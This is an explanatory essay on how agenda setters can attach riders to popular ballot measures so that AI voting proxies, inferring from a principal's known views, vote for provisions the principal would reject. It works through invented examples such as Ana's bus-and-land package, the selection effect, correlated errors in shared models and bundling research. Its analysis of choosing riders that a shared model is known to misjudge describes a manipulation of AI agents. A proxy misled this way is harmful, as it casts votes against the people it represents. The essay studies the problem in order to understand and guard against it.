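# Riders and bundled measures that exploit what an AI voting proxy infers about its principal

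## What is an AI voting proxy, and what is a rider?

An AI voting proxy is an AI system that votes for a person, called the principal, or decides how that person's vote should go, based on what it knows of the person's views. A rider is a provision that someone attaches to a more popular measure so that the two pass together. Legislators have long used riders, but AI voting proxies are new and few of them cast real votes. Riders can exploit a proxy because it often has to vote on matters its principal never mentioned, and whoever writes the ballot can put such a matter inside a measure that the principal plainly likes. If the proxy judges the whole measure by the part it knows its principal likes, it votes for the rider too.

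A proxy works from what the principal has left behind: answers to a questionnaire, instructions typed into a chat, past votes, and perhaps years of posts and messages. For many questions this is enough. Someone who has voted for every school bond for a decade probably wants the next one too. But a ballot will also contain unaddressed provisions, meaning provisions on which the principal has stated no view. For these, the proxy can infer an answer from the principal's known views, ask the principal, or abstain. Inference takes none of the principal's time but may be wrong. Asking is safer, but people want a proxy largely so that they don't have to read the ballot, and a proxy that asks about everything leaves them with that work. Abstaining forfeits the vote, even on questions where the principal would have cared a good deal.

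### Who proposes such proxies, and who runs them

AI voting systems differ in who decides the vote. Some only give advice, and a person decides. Others submit the ballot, but the principal has told them how to vote on that question. In unsupervised voting, the system works out an answer from the principal's general preferences and submits it, and the principal may never see the question. Riders are most worrying in unsupervised voting, though advice that people follow without reading comes close to the same thing.

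The best-known commercial system is closer to giving advice than to voting on its own. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business dropped ISS and Glass Lewis, the two firms that dominate the market for recommendations on how to vote shares, and turned to an internal platform called Proxy IQ. (In finance a "proxy" is the authority to vote someone else's shares.) Most accounts describe something short of unsupervised voting. According to American Banker's *JPMorgan drops proxy advisory firms in favor of AI platform*, the tool aggregates and analyzes data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings, along with in-house research. Particle.news' *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisers With In-House AI for U.S. Shareholder Votes* reports that the analysis goes to portfolio managers, with full use in the United States planned for April 1, 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *First Institutional Investor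 to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, described a platform that would "help decide" how to vote. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the firm would rely solely on an "AI-driven voting platform", which sounds more like unsupervised voting. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*, based on a company memo, reports that Proxy IQ covers every aspect of the voting process, but this could also mean that the software handles the paperwork while managers make the decisions. None of these accounts describes a system that models what an individual client of the funds would want, so Proxy IQ is a voting proxy only in a loose sense.

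The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe something closer to the definition in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Their proxy learns from a citizen's voting history and past conversations, and consults the citizen on a new ballot question only when it cannot determine their position with confidence. They present this mainly as help in deciding how to vote, and they consider letting the proxy cast the vote itself far more speculative. They concede that a system that extrapolates from one answer to another may be wrong, so they propose that the proxy check its guesses with the citizen and learn from the results how often it needs to consult them.

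Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, made a similar proposal in a post of February 21, 2026, but his included casting votes from the start. A personal language model would study its user's writing, conversation history and stated preferences, and vote accordingly. When unsure, it would ask the user and provide the relevant context. Buterin is interested in decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, whose members vote on how to run a software project and spend its treasury. Members' votes are usually weighted by the digital tokens they hold. Votes are held so often that most members stop taking part. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* reports that a month before the post, he had suggested AI as a remedy for this fatigue but warned against adopting it at full scale.

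Both designs depend on the proxy noticing when it is unsure, and a rider can make that less likely. If the principal clearly supports the main measure, a proxy that judges the package by that measure alone has no obvious reason to stop and ask.

The Near Foundation, which oversees another blockchain, is working on AI delegates that it calls "digital twins", with the stated goal of eventually letting them vote unsupervised. Lane Rettig, a researcher there, told Cointelegraph that the system was still in development and would arrive in stages, starting with something like a chatbot, then delegates for large groups, and finally one for each member. He said critical decisions would still need a human, as CoinCentral's *Near Foundation Unveils AI Delegates to Boost DAO Voting Participation* also reports. House of Stake, the network's governance body, puts agents that represent thousands of stakeholders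 in the third phase of its plan. It has also partnered with Stanford OpenLab and says the community will evaluate prototypes from that work.

Unsupervised voting has already happened in at least one place. In September 2024 the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, lent 7 million of its ARB voting tokens for a year to a project called Event Horizon, which was to share the voting power among small holders who otherwise had almost none. For six months only 10 to 15 people voted on a typical proposal. Event Horizon then gave each user an AI agent, and within two weeks it counted more than 150 voters. Users set up their agents by answering a few questions, which took under two minutes, yet by Event Horizon's reckoning each voter in the pool represented about 43,000 ARB, or some $21,500 at the token price it used.

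After that, Event Horizon explained, the agent goes on representing the user's interests "until told otherwise". The user can tell it how to vote on a particular proposal, which is voting under instructions, or leave it alone, which is unsupervised voting. As safeguards, users can preview a vote and read the agent's reasons, and the agents read the forum debate as well as the proposal, so they may see a warning from a human critic who has spotted a bad clause. The project had little evidence of how well the agents matched their users. Event Horizon planned to follow up with users after votes, but it also proposed to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction, even though a user who never looks at the votes will not notice a rider and will go on using the agent.

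The DAO soon shrank the experiment. L2BEAT, a research group that votes in the DAO, pointed out that AI voting had not been part of the original plan and asked members to reconsider the loan. In the vote that followed, from May 29 to June 5, 2025, the most popular option was to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB, and the other 6.9 million went back to the treasury. The delegates who gave reasons in the forum thread, *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, talked mostly about mandate and scale, and several were friendly to AI agents as long as the pool could not swing a close vote. The pool continued at the smaller size, and the record of Event Horizon's *AGV* ballot (2025) shows it voting in a council election from November 27 to December 3 of that year.

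### Packages, riders and logrolls

The agenda setter is whoever decides what goes to the vote and which provisions share one question. In a legislature this may be a committee chair; for a citizens' initiative it is whoever drafts the petition. A package is a set of provisions put to a single yes-or-no vote. If the package fails, the status quo, meaning the existing law or policy, stays in force. The favored measure is the part of the package that the principal is known to support. Most ballot measures today are strictly binary, as Schneier and Sanders observe in the AI Frontiers excerpt, so a voter who likes the favored measure but dislikes what came with it cannot strike out the rest.

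People often use "rider" and "logrolling" interchangeably, and courts and scholars have too. Logrolling means combining provisions that each lack a majority so that their supporters together form one. The legal scholar Michael Gilbert, in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006), argued that riding is a different and more threatening practice. In a logroll, legislators trade votes and each side gets something. In riding, a legislator with control over procedure attaches a self-serving provision to a popular bill and need not offer the provision's opponents anything. Gilbert concluded that logrolling always leaves a majority of legislators better off, though it can badly hurt the minority, and that riding always leaves a majority worse off. He credited Daniel Lowenstein, who had studied ballot initiatives, with seeing the difference earlier.

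Two invented cases with three legislators show how it works. The numbers are gains and losses relative to the status quo, and each legislator votes for any measure that brings them a gain.

| Put to the vote | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | +5 | −2 | −2 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| Harbor | −2 | +5 | −2 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| Bridge and harbor together (a logroll) | +3 | +3 | −4 | passes, 2 to 1 |
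| School repairs | +5 | +5 | +5 | passes, 3 to 0 |
| Tax exemption | −2 | −2 | +4 | fails, 1 to 2 |
| School repairs with the exemption (a rider) | +3 | +3 | +9 | passes, 3 to 0 |

A and B end up with +3 in both packages. The logroll raises them from 0 to 3, because both projects would fail without it, and leaves C worse off. The rider lowers them from 5 to 3, because the school repairs would pass without the exemption, and C, who arranged it, gave them nothing in return.

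This also shows that "worse off" in Gilbert's claim has to mean worse off than under the clean bill, since the majority still does better than under the status quo. If the exemption had made A and B 7 points worse off each, more than they gained from the repairs, they would have voted the package down, provided that they had read it and knew their own interests. Informed voters therefore limit how bad a rider can be for the people whose votes it needs, but that limit is not guaranteed when a proxy votes without knowing what the rider is worth to its principal.

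### Ana's ballot

Suppose a voter named Ana has an AI voting proxy. She values a ballot measure to fund the local buses at +6 points, with the status quo at zero. The agenda setter has attached a provision to sell a piece of public land. Ana has never said or written anything about the land, or voted on anything like it. If she looked into the sale, she would find that it was worth −8 to her. The package is therefore worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her, and she would be better off if it failed.

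Adding the points assumes that Ana's preferences are separable, meaning that her view of one provision does not depend on whether the other passes. The land sale is worth −8 points to her and the new buses are worth 6, whether each passes alone or with the other.

If the land sale were less harmful, worth −4 to Ana, the package would come to 6 − 4 = +2. She would still rather have the buses alone, but that choice is not on the ballot, and she prefers the package to the status quo. A proxy that votes yes therefore serves her well, even though it helps pass something she dislikes. A proxy that rejected every package with an unwelcome part would lose her the buses and many ordinary compromises. Gilbert argues that lawmakers should keep the parts of a bargain in one bill so that observers can see what was traded for what.

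Ana therefore needs protection only from bundles whose rider harms her more than the favored measure helps her, which in her case means any rider worse than −6. If she studied the ballot herself, she would vote for the package with the −4 rider and against the one with the −8 rider. But her proxy has the same evidence in both cases, namely that she wants the buses and has never mentioned the land.

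## How does inference carry a provision the principal never considered?

To vote on Ana's package, her proxy must reduce what it knows about her to a single yes or no. Some designs do this with explicit arithmetic, and others use a language model that reads the ballot text and answers. The arithmetic is easier to follow, and it shows exactly where the calculation omits the land sale.

### From past approvals to a vote

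*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) describes software delegates for a group that votes repeatedly, each standing in for one member who misses a round. Every proposal has a number for each of a few features, such as cost-effectiveness, feasibility and impact. The delegate uses the proposals that the member approved or passed over in earlier rounds to estimate how much weight the member gives to each feature, and the threshold score a proposal needs to win the member's approval. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to 1. The delegate approves a new proposal if the weighted sum of its features reaches the threshold.

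Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana's proxy uses three features, each running from 0 to 1, and that her past approvals yield the weights below and a threshold of 0.5. (These scores are on a different scale from the points that measure what the package is worth to her.)

| Feature | Ana's weight | Buses alone | Buses and land sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better public transport | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
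| Low cost to taxpayers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Clean air | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Total score | | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The proxy approves the buses on their own and scores the package even higher. The land sale brings in money, which improves the package's score on cost, but the model has no feature for public land, so losing the land doesn't lower the score.

The designers could add a feature for keeping land public. They would have to frame it as something desirable, because without negative weights a harm can only be represented as a low value on a desirable feature. But if no earlier proposal affected public land, Ana's approvals contain no evidence of how much she cares about it, and the proxy would still have to guess.

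Shah and colleagues tested their delegates in simulations where 20 voters chose among five alternatives in each of 50 rounds. When delegates filled in for absent members, fairness held up reasonably well until more than half the members were absent. But five features described each alternative completely, and the delegates knew all five, so a delegate never had to vote on something its model left out.

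A language model doesn't need a list of features. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gave a model a voter's written profile and a policy proposal, and asked for a reason and a yes-or-no vote. A model that reads the whole proposal can detect a land sale that no designer thought of. But it can also answer without assessing what each provision is worth to the voter, and its reason may discuss only buses.

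### Four errors

The crudest error is to judge the whole text by its main topic. The title and most of the pages concern buses, and Ana likes buses, so the proxy scores the package +6 and votes yes without considering the land sale. This is more likely when the proxy sees only a summary. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked language models to vote as members of Congress on 1,221 floor votes, using a description of each. That is reasonable in a study of ideology, but a proxy that works from descriptions depends on whoever wrote them. If the summary on Ana's ballot omits the land sale, even a careful proxy will score the package +6.

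A proxy that does go through the provisions one by one may find that Ana has no recorded view on the land and score the sale at zero. It computes 6 + 0 = +6 and again votes yes. But a zero can mean either that Ana doesn't care what happens to the land or that she may care a great deal and the proxy can't tell in which direction. The sum is the same in both cases, but it's worth finding out more only in the second.

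In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) distinguish these two meanings in robots that learn tasks from people. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may steer well clear of a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The robot's starting estimate of how much that distance matters is then centered on zero, as is its estimate for the distance to an apple on the table, which really is irrelevant. But the estimate for the person is spread over a wide range of values, while the one for the apple is concentrated near zero, so the robot asks about the distance to the person. A voting proxy that stores only the zero loses this distinction.

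*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same mistake with a hypothetical designer who expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she writes an objective that doesn't mention lava. A robot that takes the objective literally drives through the lava. The paper's alternative robot treats the objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places she had in mind, which leaves open what she would want around lava. In simulation, this approach and a preference for avoiding risk were enough to make the robot go around the lava. Ana likewise made her remarks about buses when nobody was proposing to sell the land.

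The proxy may fill in the blank from views that usually go with support for buses. Suppose most bus supporters also want more housing, and the buyer of the land plans to build some. The proxy might put the sale at +3 and the package at +9, and it would be more confident in this wrong answer than a proxy that had written down zero. Such guesses are often right, but *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs constrain one another only weakly, and that tighter belief systems are concentrated among the politically engaged. The same paper cites Shi and Haupt (2026), who found that when language models play philosophers, their answers correlate too strongly from one question to the next. A proxy with this fault would infer too much from Ana's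 support for buses.

Predicting a person's views from their party is a cruder version of the same inference. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models predicted citizens' policy preferences better than a rule that assumed each citizen shared the policies of their preferred party or politician. A proxy can therefore do better than party labels when it has enough of a person's own views. Ana has left no views on public land, so her party label may be most of the evidence her proxy has on that issue.

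The sponsor's name can mislead in the same way. *LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025) analyzed transport bills in South Korea's 21st National Assembly and found that sponsors' characteristics and party affiliations were among the main influences on policymaking. A proxy trained on ordinary bills would therefore have good reason to treat the sponsor as evidence. If Ana has backed every measure from a certain councilor, and that councilor sponsors the buses, the proxy may infer that she also supports the land sale, even though someone else wrote that provision.

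Past votes on packages are a less obvious source of false patterns. Suppose Ana once voted for a new library that came with the sale of a parking lot, because she wanted the library enough to accept the sale. If the proxy assumes she could have had the library alone, it will conclude that she likes selling public land. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) illustrates the general problem with a robot that watches someone buy an expensive, flashy package of peanuts. The robot wrongly assumes that the shopper could also see a cheaper package with more peanuts, so it infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about a person's options updates strongly toward the opposite of what the person wants. A voting proxy that makes this mistake can treat its principal's vote for a package with one rider as evidence that she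 would support the next rider.

The remaining error concerns the buses themselves. Ana's +6 is the difference in value to her between funded and unfunded buses. Suppose an existing law already pays for them and the measure merely repeats it, as some real ballot measures do. The buses will run whether or not the package passes, so their inclusion adds 0 and the package is worth 0 − 8 = −8. A proxy that looks only at what Ana wants still computes +6, because she wants buses as much as before. The delegates of Shah and colleagues could also make this error, since they compare a proposal's features with a fixed threshold rather than with what happens if the proposal fails. Their designers could avoid it by defining each feature as a change from current law.

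A measure can harm Ana even if it only partly repeats existing law. If existing law already provides 4 of her 6 points, the measure adds only 2. She would have accepted a rider worth −4 to gain the full 6, but now the bundle leaves her with 2 − 4 = −2.

### Why an attached provision is worse than a random one

Scoring the land sale at zero would be reasonable if the provision had been picked at random. Suppose that an unaddressed provision is equally likely to be worth +8 or −8 to Ana. Its expected worth is zero, so the package's is 6 + 0 = +6. If the proxy votes yes, she gains 14 points half the time and loses 2 the other half. But somebody chose to put the land sale on the same question as the buses, and that choice is evidence of what the sale is worth to her.

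Provisions that an agenda setter chooses to attach are, on average, worse for the principal than provisions picked at random. This is called the selection effect. One plausible cause is that a provision most voters like can often pass by itself, so an agenda setter has more reason to attach an unpopular one.

Suppose that agenda setters attach helpful provisions only a tenth as often as harmful ones. Out of 100 provisions of each kind, they might attach 50 harmful ones and 5 helpful ones. Of the resulting 55 riders, 10 in 11 are harmful, so the expected worth of a rider is

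(1/11) × 8 + (10/11) × (−8) = −72/11, or about −6.5.

The package's expected value is now 6 − 72/11 = −6/11, so a proxy that votes yes loses Ana about 0.5 points on average. The loss looks small because the average combines ten packages that each leave her 2 points worse off with one that leaves her 14 points better off.

There is a tipping point between +6 and −0.5 where voting yes stops being worthwhile. Let *r* be the rate at which agenda setters attach helpful provisions, divided by the rate at which they attach harmful ones. A rider is then helpful with probability *r*/(1 + *r*) and harmful with probability 1/(1 + *r*), which makes the package's expected worth

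6 − 8 × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

This equals zero when 6(1 + *r*) = 8(1 − *r*), which gives 14*r* = 2 and *r* = 1/7. If Ana's proxy knows nothing else about the rider, it should vote yes when agenda setters attach helpful provisions more than a seventh as often as harmful ones, and no when they do so less often.

| Helpful provisions attached, relative to harmful ones | Expected worth of the rider | Expected worth of the package |
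|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 0 | +6 |
| Half as often | −2.7 | +3.3 |
| A quarter as often | −4.8 | +1.2 |
| A seventh as often | −6 | 0 |
| A tenth as often | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Never | −8 | −2 |

Selection must be quite strong to outweigh the buses, but only because Ana gets the full +6 from them. More generally, if the favored measure is worth *v* to the principal and the rider is worth either +*h* or −*h*, with *h* larger than *v*, the tipping point is (*h* − *v*)/(*h* + *v*). If existing law already provides 4 of the 6 points, *v* is 2 and the tipping point rises from 1/7 to 6/10, so a fairly mild bias makes yes the wrong vote. If the measure adds nothing to existing law, any bias does. A proxy that ignores existing law will therefore also underestimate how much the selection effect matters.

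The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the real ratio surely varies widely. Many provisions share a question with a popular measure for good reasons. A bus measure needs a clause on who will run the buses, and a drafter worried about losing may add something voters like. In such cases *r* could be above 1. But an agenda setter who knows how the proxy draws its inferences can pick a rider to exploit them, and *r* may then be close to zero.

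Testing a proxy on ordinary proposals won't reveal the problem. Shah and colleagues drew every feature of every alternative at random in their simulations, so the delegates never faced a proposal that someone had chosen because the delegates would misjudge it. A proxy could misjudge most of the riders it meets even if it judges most randomly drawn provisions correctly.

### When someone optimizes an incomplete objective

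AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a robot works toward an objective that omits some of what a person values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves the best-known result about it. (The paper calls the incomplete objective a "proxy," a sense unrelated to voting.) In its model, the person cares about several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on it.

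Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by reducing it and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes. This need not leave the person worse off overall, so they add two conditions under which it does. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The person's total utility eventually drops below any given level if that attribute can fall low enough.

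In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth uses an example to show why the second condition matters. Someone values happiness and beauty equally, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow about 4.25 units of happiness if there is no beauty. Maximizing happiness alone leads to that outcome. The total falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each, because there was less beauty to lose.

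Neth concludes that the theorem shows only how bad things would get if the floor were low enough, which it may not be. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, and proposes a more modest condition. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and driving it to the minimum would leave the world worse than it is now, whatever else improved, then optimization must eventually do harm. This condition is easier to accept for something like public land, since it requires only that better buses could not make up for losing all of it.

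Mentioning every attribute would not remove the danger either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an objective that responds to everything people value can still lead to catastrophe. In one example, an agent controls a railroad junction with four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as its designers do, but gives its highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Ana's proxy could likewise value nearly every package correctly and still serve her badly if the agenda setter offers the one package it misjudges.

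Ana's proxy responds to the buses and not to the land, so an agenda setter can do anything with the land without losing her vote. In the three-feature example, selling the land even raised the score, because the money lowered the cost to taxpayers. The robot in the theorem makes the same kind of exchange, giving up something its objective omits to get more of something it includes.

An agenda setter can also propose something worse than such exchanges. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell briefly consider a robot that adds a tiny amount to an attribute in the objective while destroying a huge amount of one that the objective omits. The best outcome a person can guarantee against this robot is to gain nothing, by switching it off at once. They call this result unsatisfying and then assume an efficient robot, which reduces omitted attributes only when this serves the objective. That assumption makes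 little sense for an agenda setter, who could sell the land cheaply to a friend and spend none of the money on buses.

But the agenda setter isn't trying to raise the proxy's score. They only need the proxy to vote yes, and beyond that they pursue their own interests, which may or may not conflict with Ana's. An agenda setter who wants more parks might attach a provision she would have liked. The robot, by contrast, does harm without anyone wanting it, because the attributes compete for resources. So the theorem can't show that riders must hurt the principal. Whether they do depends on what agenda setters want, which affects Ana's example through the ratio *r*. Neth also notes that the model leaves out strategic interaction, which is much of what an agenda setter does.

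Another difference is that the theorem describes where a long process ends up, while a ballot measure is a single offer. A single package limits how much Ana can lose, and other voters may notice the land sale and defeat the measure. A long series of packages would be more like the robot's gradual optimization, since each could take a little more of something the proxy doesn't count.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the harm disappears if the robot can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, because any gain on the objective is then a real gain for the person. Ana's proxy can't do this on a yes-or-no ballot, because a vote for the buses is also a vote for the land sale.

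## How much can an agenda setter gain this way?

Informed voters accept a rider only if it harms them no more than the favored measure benefits them. This limit follows from a model of public budgets in Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978).

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

The agenda setter in the model is an official, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend as much as possible but needs a majority of voters to approve the budget. The official makes one proposal. If it fails, spending falls back to a level that the law sets and the official can't change. Each voter has an ideal budget, likes budgets less the further they are from it on either side, and votes yes if the proposal is at least as good for them as the fall-back. The official knows every voter's preferences and so proposes the largest budget that a majority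 will accept.

As an invented example, suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fall-back is $80, she will accept anything up to $120. If the fall-back is $0, she will accept up to $200, twice what she wants. The worse the fall-back is for her, the more the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because this raises the fall-back.

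If Ana reads the ballot and knows her own preferences, the agenda setter can likewise attach a rider that makes her worse off by just under 6 points and still get her vote. She ends up barely better off than with no package. As in the budget model, a better status quo lowers the limit, so a rider can't harm her as much and still win her vote if existing law already pays for some of the buses.

If a proxy scores unaddressed provisions at zero, its vote doesn't limit how much an agenda setter can gain. The proxy computes +6 whether the land sale is worth −5, −8 or −80 to Ana. How much she can lose then depends on how much land the city owns, on the courts and on the other voters. For the vote to set a limit, the proxy's score has to depend on what the rider does. Deducting a fixed amount for every unaddressed provision wouldn't be enough, because with a deduction of 3 points, the package would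 score +3 however harmful the rider is.

The agenda setter's gain can differ from Ana's loss. Selling the land might cost residents millions and earn the agenda setter only a small favor from the buyer. In the budget model the gain is extra spending, and in most of the research on packages it is the number of issues on which the agenda setter gets their way.

### From one voter to an electorate

One wrong vote rarely changes a result, so the agenda setter needs to mislead many proxies at once. Suppose that 35 of 100 voters would support the package if they read it. It fails, 35 to 65. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 use the same AI model as their proxy, and that 14 of them would support the package and 26 would oppose it, the same proportion as among the other voters. All 40 have told the model that they want better buses. Because of the rider, the model wrongly infers that all 40 would support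 the package, and it casts 40 yes votes. The other 60 voters read the ballot themselves, and 21 of them vote yes. The package now passes, 61 to 39.

More generally, let *s* be the share of voters who would support the package on reading it, and *q* the share who use the fooled proxy. Support is then *q* + (1 − *q*)*s*, which exceeds one half when

*q* > (1/2 − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

| Support among voters who read the package | Share of voters who must use the fooled proxy |
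|---|---|
| 45% | more than 9% |
| 35% | more than 23% |
| 20% | more than 37% |
| 5% | more than 47% |
| None | more than 50% |

An agenda setter needs to fool only a small block of proxies to pass a rider that slightly less than half the voters would accept. If everyone would reject the rider, it passes only when more than half the electorate uses fooled proxies.

The calculation assumes that all 40 principals like the buses. If 10 of them had told the model that they didn't, it would vote no for them, and the package would get 30 + 21 = 51 votes, just enough to pass. The calculation also assumes that everyone votes, but people without a proxy may forget to. If only 20 of those 60 people vote, 7 of them for the package, it wins 47 of the 60 votes cast, or 78 percent. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, extended their model to uncertain turnout, which makes an official's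 planning harder. Proxies would make turnout more predictable.

### Why shared models make errors add up

The 40 voters in the example all use the same model, and this matters more than how often the model is wrong. Suppose each model is fooled by one rider in four and otherwise votes as its principal would want. If the 40 voters used 40 unrelated models, a typical rider would fool about 6 or 7 of the 26 proxies whose principals oppose the package. Average support would be 41.5 votes, too few to pass. The package would pass only if the rider fooled at least 16 of the 26, which has a chance of less than one in 10,000.

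With one shared model, average support over all riders is still 41.5, but it is 61 for a quarter of the riders and 35 for the rest. An agenda setter who picked riders at random would win a quarter of the time. One who can find out which riders fool the model will choose from that quarter and win every time.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a general formula. Suppose each of *N* AI agents makes an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

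(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

As *N* grows, the first term shrinks toward zero because unrelated errors cancel, but the second term stays the same. Ross and colleagues found that when seven language models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios, averaging could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half that of a single model.

Correlation did no harm in Ross and colleagues' simulated market while the models had accurate information, and prices came closer to the asset's true value as more models traded. But when every model read the same misleading comments, which said the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, the average pricing error in markets made up entirely of language models rose to five to seven times the baseline. Voting proxies also all read the same ballot text, but Ross and colleagues tested only trading and leave open whether the same thing happens elsewhere.

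Using models from different companies would help only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models are now a few generations old, but if Kim and colleagues are right that accurate models share more errors,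 newer models' errors may be more alike.

A single proxy that polled several models and followed the majority would have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority often outvoted it.

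All these questions had correct answers that didn't depend on who was asking. A voting proxy also has its principal's data, which should make proxies differ. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) lists the degree of personalization, the number of providers and the similarity of their models among the conditions that decide whether AI advice becomes a monoculture. But personal data helps least with a provision the principal has never addressed. If none of the 40 principals has ever mentioned public land, their proxies have little to use except the shared model's assumptions about it.

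### Sorting many issues into packages

An agenda setter with a long list of issues can also choose which ones to bundle. Several studies, none involving AI, show how much the setter can gain this way even when every voter judges every package correctly.

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) assumes that preferences are separable and that every issue matters equally to every voter, so each issue is worth either +1 or −1 to each voter. Voters support a package if they like more of its issues than they dislike. The agenda setter has no vote and wants the opposite of what the majority wants on every issue. One of the paper's examples has five voters and three issues.

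| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Voters in favor | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The package passes 3 to 2, although issues 2 and 3 would each have failed by the same margin. It gives the group a total of +1 relative to the status quo, but issue 1 alone would have given them +3.

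Random packages do little damage in this model and are slightly better than nothing on average. To see what a hostile agenda setter could do with real opinions, Jones and colleagues took answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey on 11 issues, including an assault-weapons ban, immigration levels and health spending. They formed 1,000 imaginary committees, each with 10 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 11 others, and searched for the most damaging way to divide the issues into packages. In every committee the agenda setter could defeat the majority on most issues, usually 7 or 8 of the 11, and in one committee 10.

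These figures overstate what riders alone can do. Jones and colleagues count an issue as won if the agenda setter passes something unpopular or blocks something popular. In the committee that lost on 10 issues, the agenda setter won by getting popular proposals rejected. To keep the search manageable, they also dropped the four issues with the most agreement, which would probably have been the hardest to manipulate.

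The agenda setter in the test knows how every member feels about every issue, and Jones and colleagues say that the manipulation depends on this. Their model also doesn't allow indifference, so they excluded anyone who was neutral on any of the 11 issues, which left 844 of 8,280 respondents. The excluded respondents are more like a proxy's principal, since most principals will have given no view on at least one issue. The test therefore can't show what happens when a proxy infers views that its principal never gave.

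Finding the best way to divide issues into packages could in principle be too hard for the agenda setter. A computer can check all 678,570 ways to divide 11 issues, but 15 issues allow about 1.4 billion. In *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation*, Alon, Falik and colleagues (2013) studied a committee chair who wants every issue approved. They proved that deciding whether any division achieves this is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

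This offers little protection in practice, because the hard cases are unusual. Alon and colleagues also considered committees in which each member agrees with the chair on each issue independently and with the same probability. If that probability is at least one half and there are many issues, a division that gets everything approved almost always exists, and the chair can find it quickly. At exactly one half, the chair takes issues that fall slightly short of a majority and groups them in threes. Some of these small packages pass, and the chair puts everything left over into one large package, which then has just enough support.

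Below one half, bundling almost never gets even one issue approved unless the committee is tiny compared with the number of issues. Voters who mostly disagree with an agenda setter are therefore fairly safe in this model as long as they know what they want. They lose that safety when their proxies are fooled, as happened when the package with 35 supporters won 61 votes.

### Using the same favored measure more than once

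An agenda setter can divide a popular policy into parts and bundle each part with a measure that would fail alone. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) has an example of bundling with three voters and three policies, on education, gun control and taxes. Each policy is worth +3 to a different voter and −2 to each of the others, so each would fail alone. Any two together would pass, because two voters would each gain 1 point. All three together would fail, because every voter would lose 1 point.

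The agenda setter can still pass all three policies by splitting each in half and pairing the halves in three bills: education with guns, education with taxes, and guns with taxes. Each bill gives two voters half a point and passes 2 to 1. But once all three bills have passed, the policies are fully in force and every voter is 1 point worse off than under the status quo. Gilbert's conclusion that a logroll leaves a majority better off holds for each bill, but not for the series.

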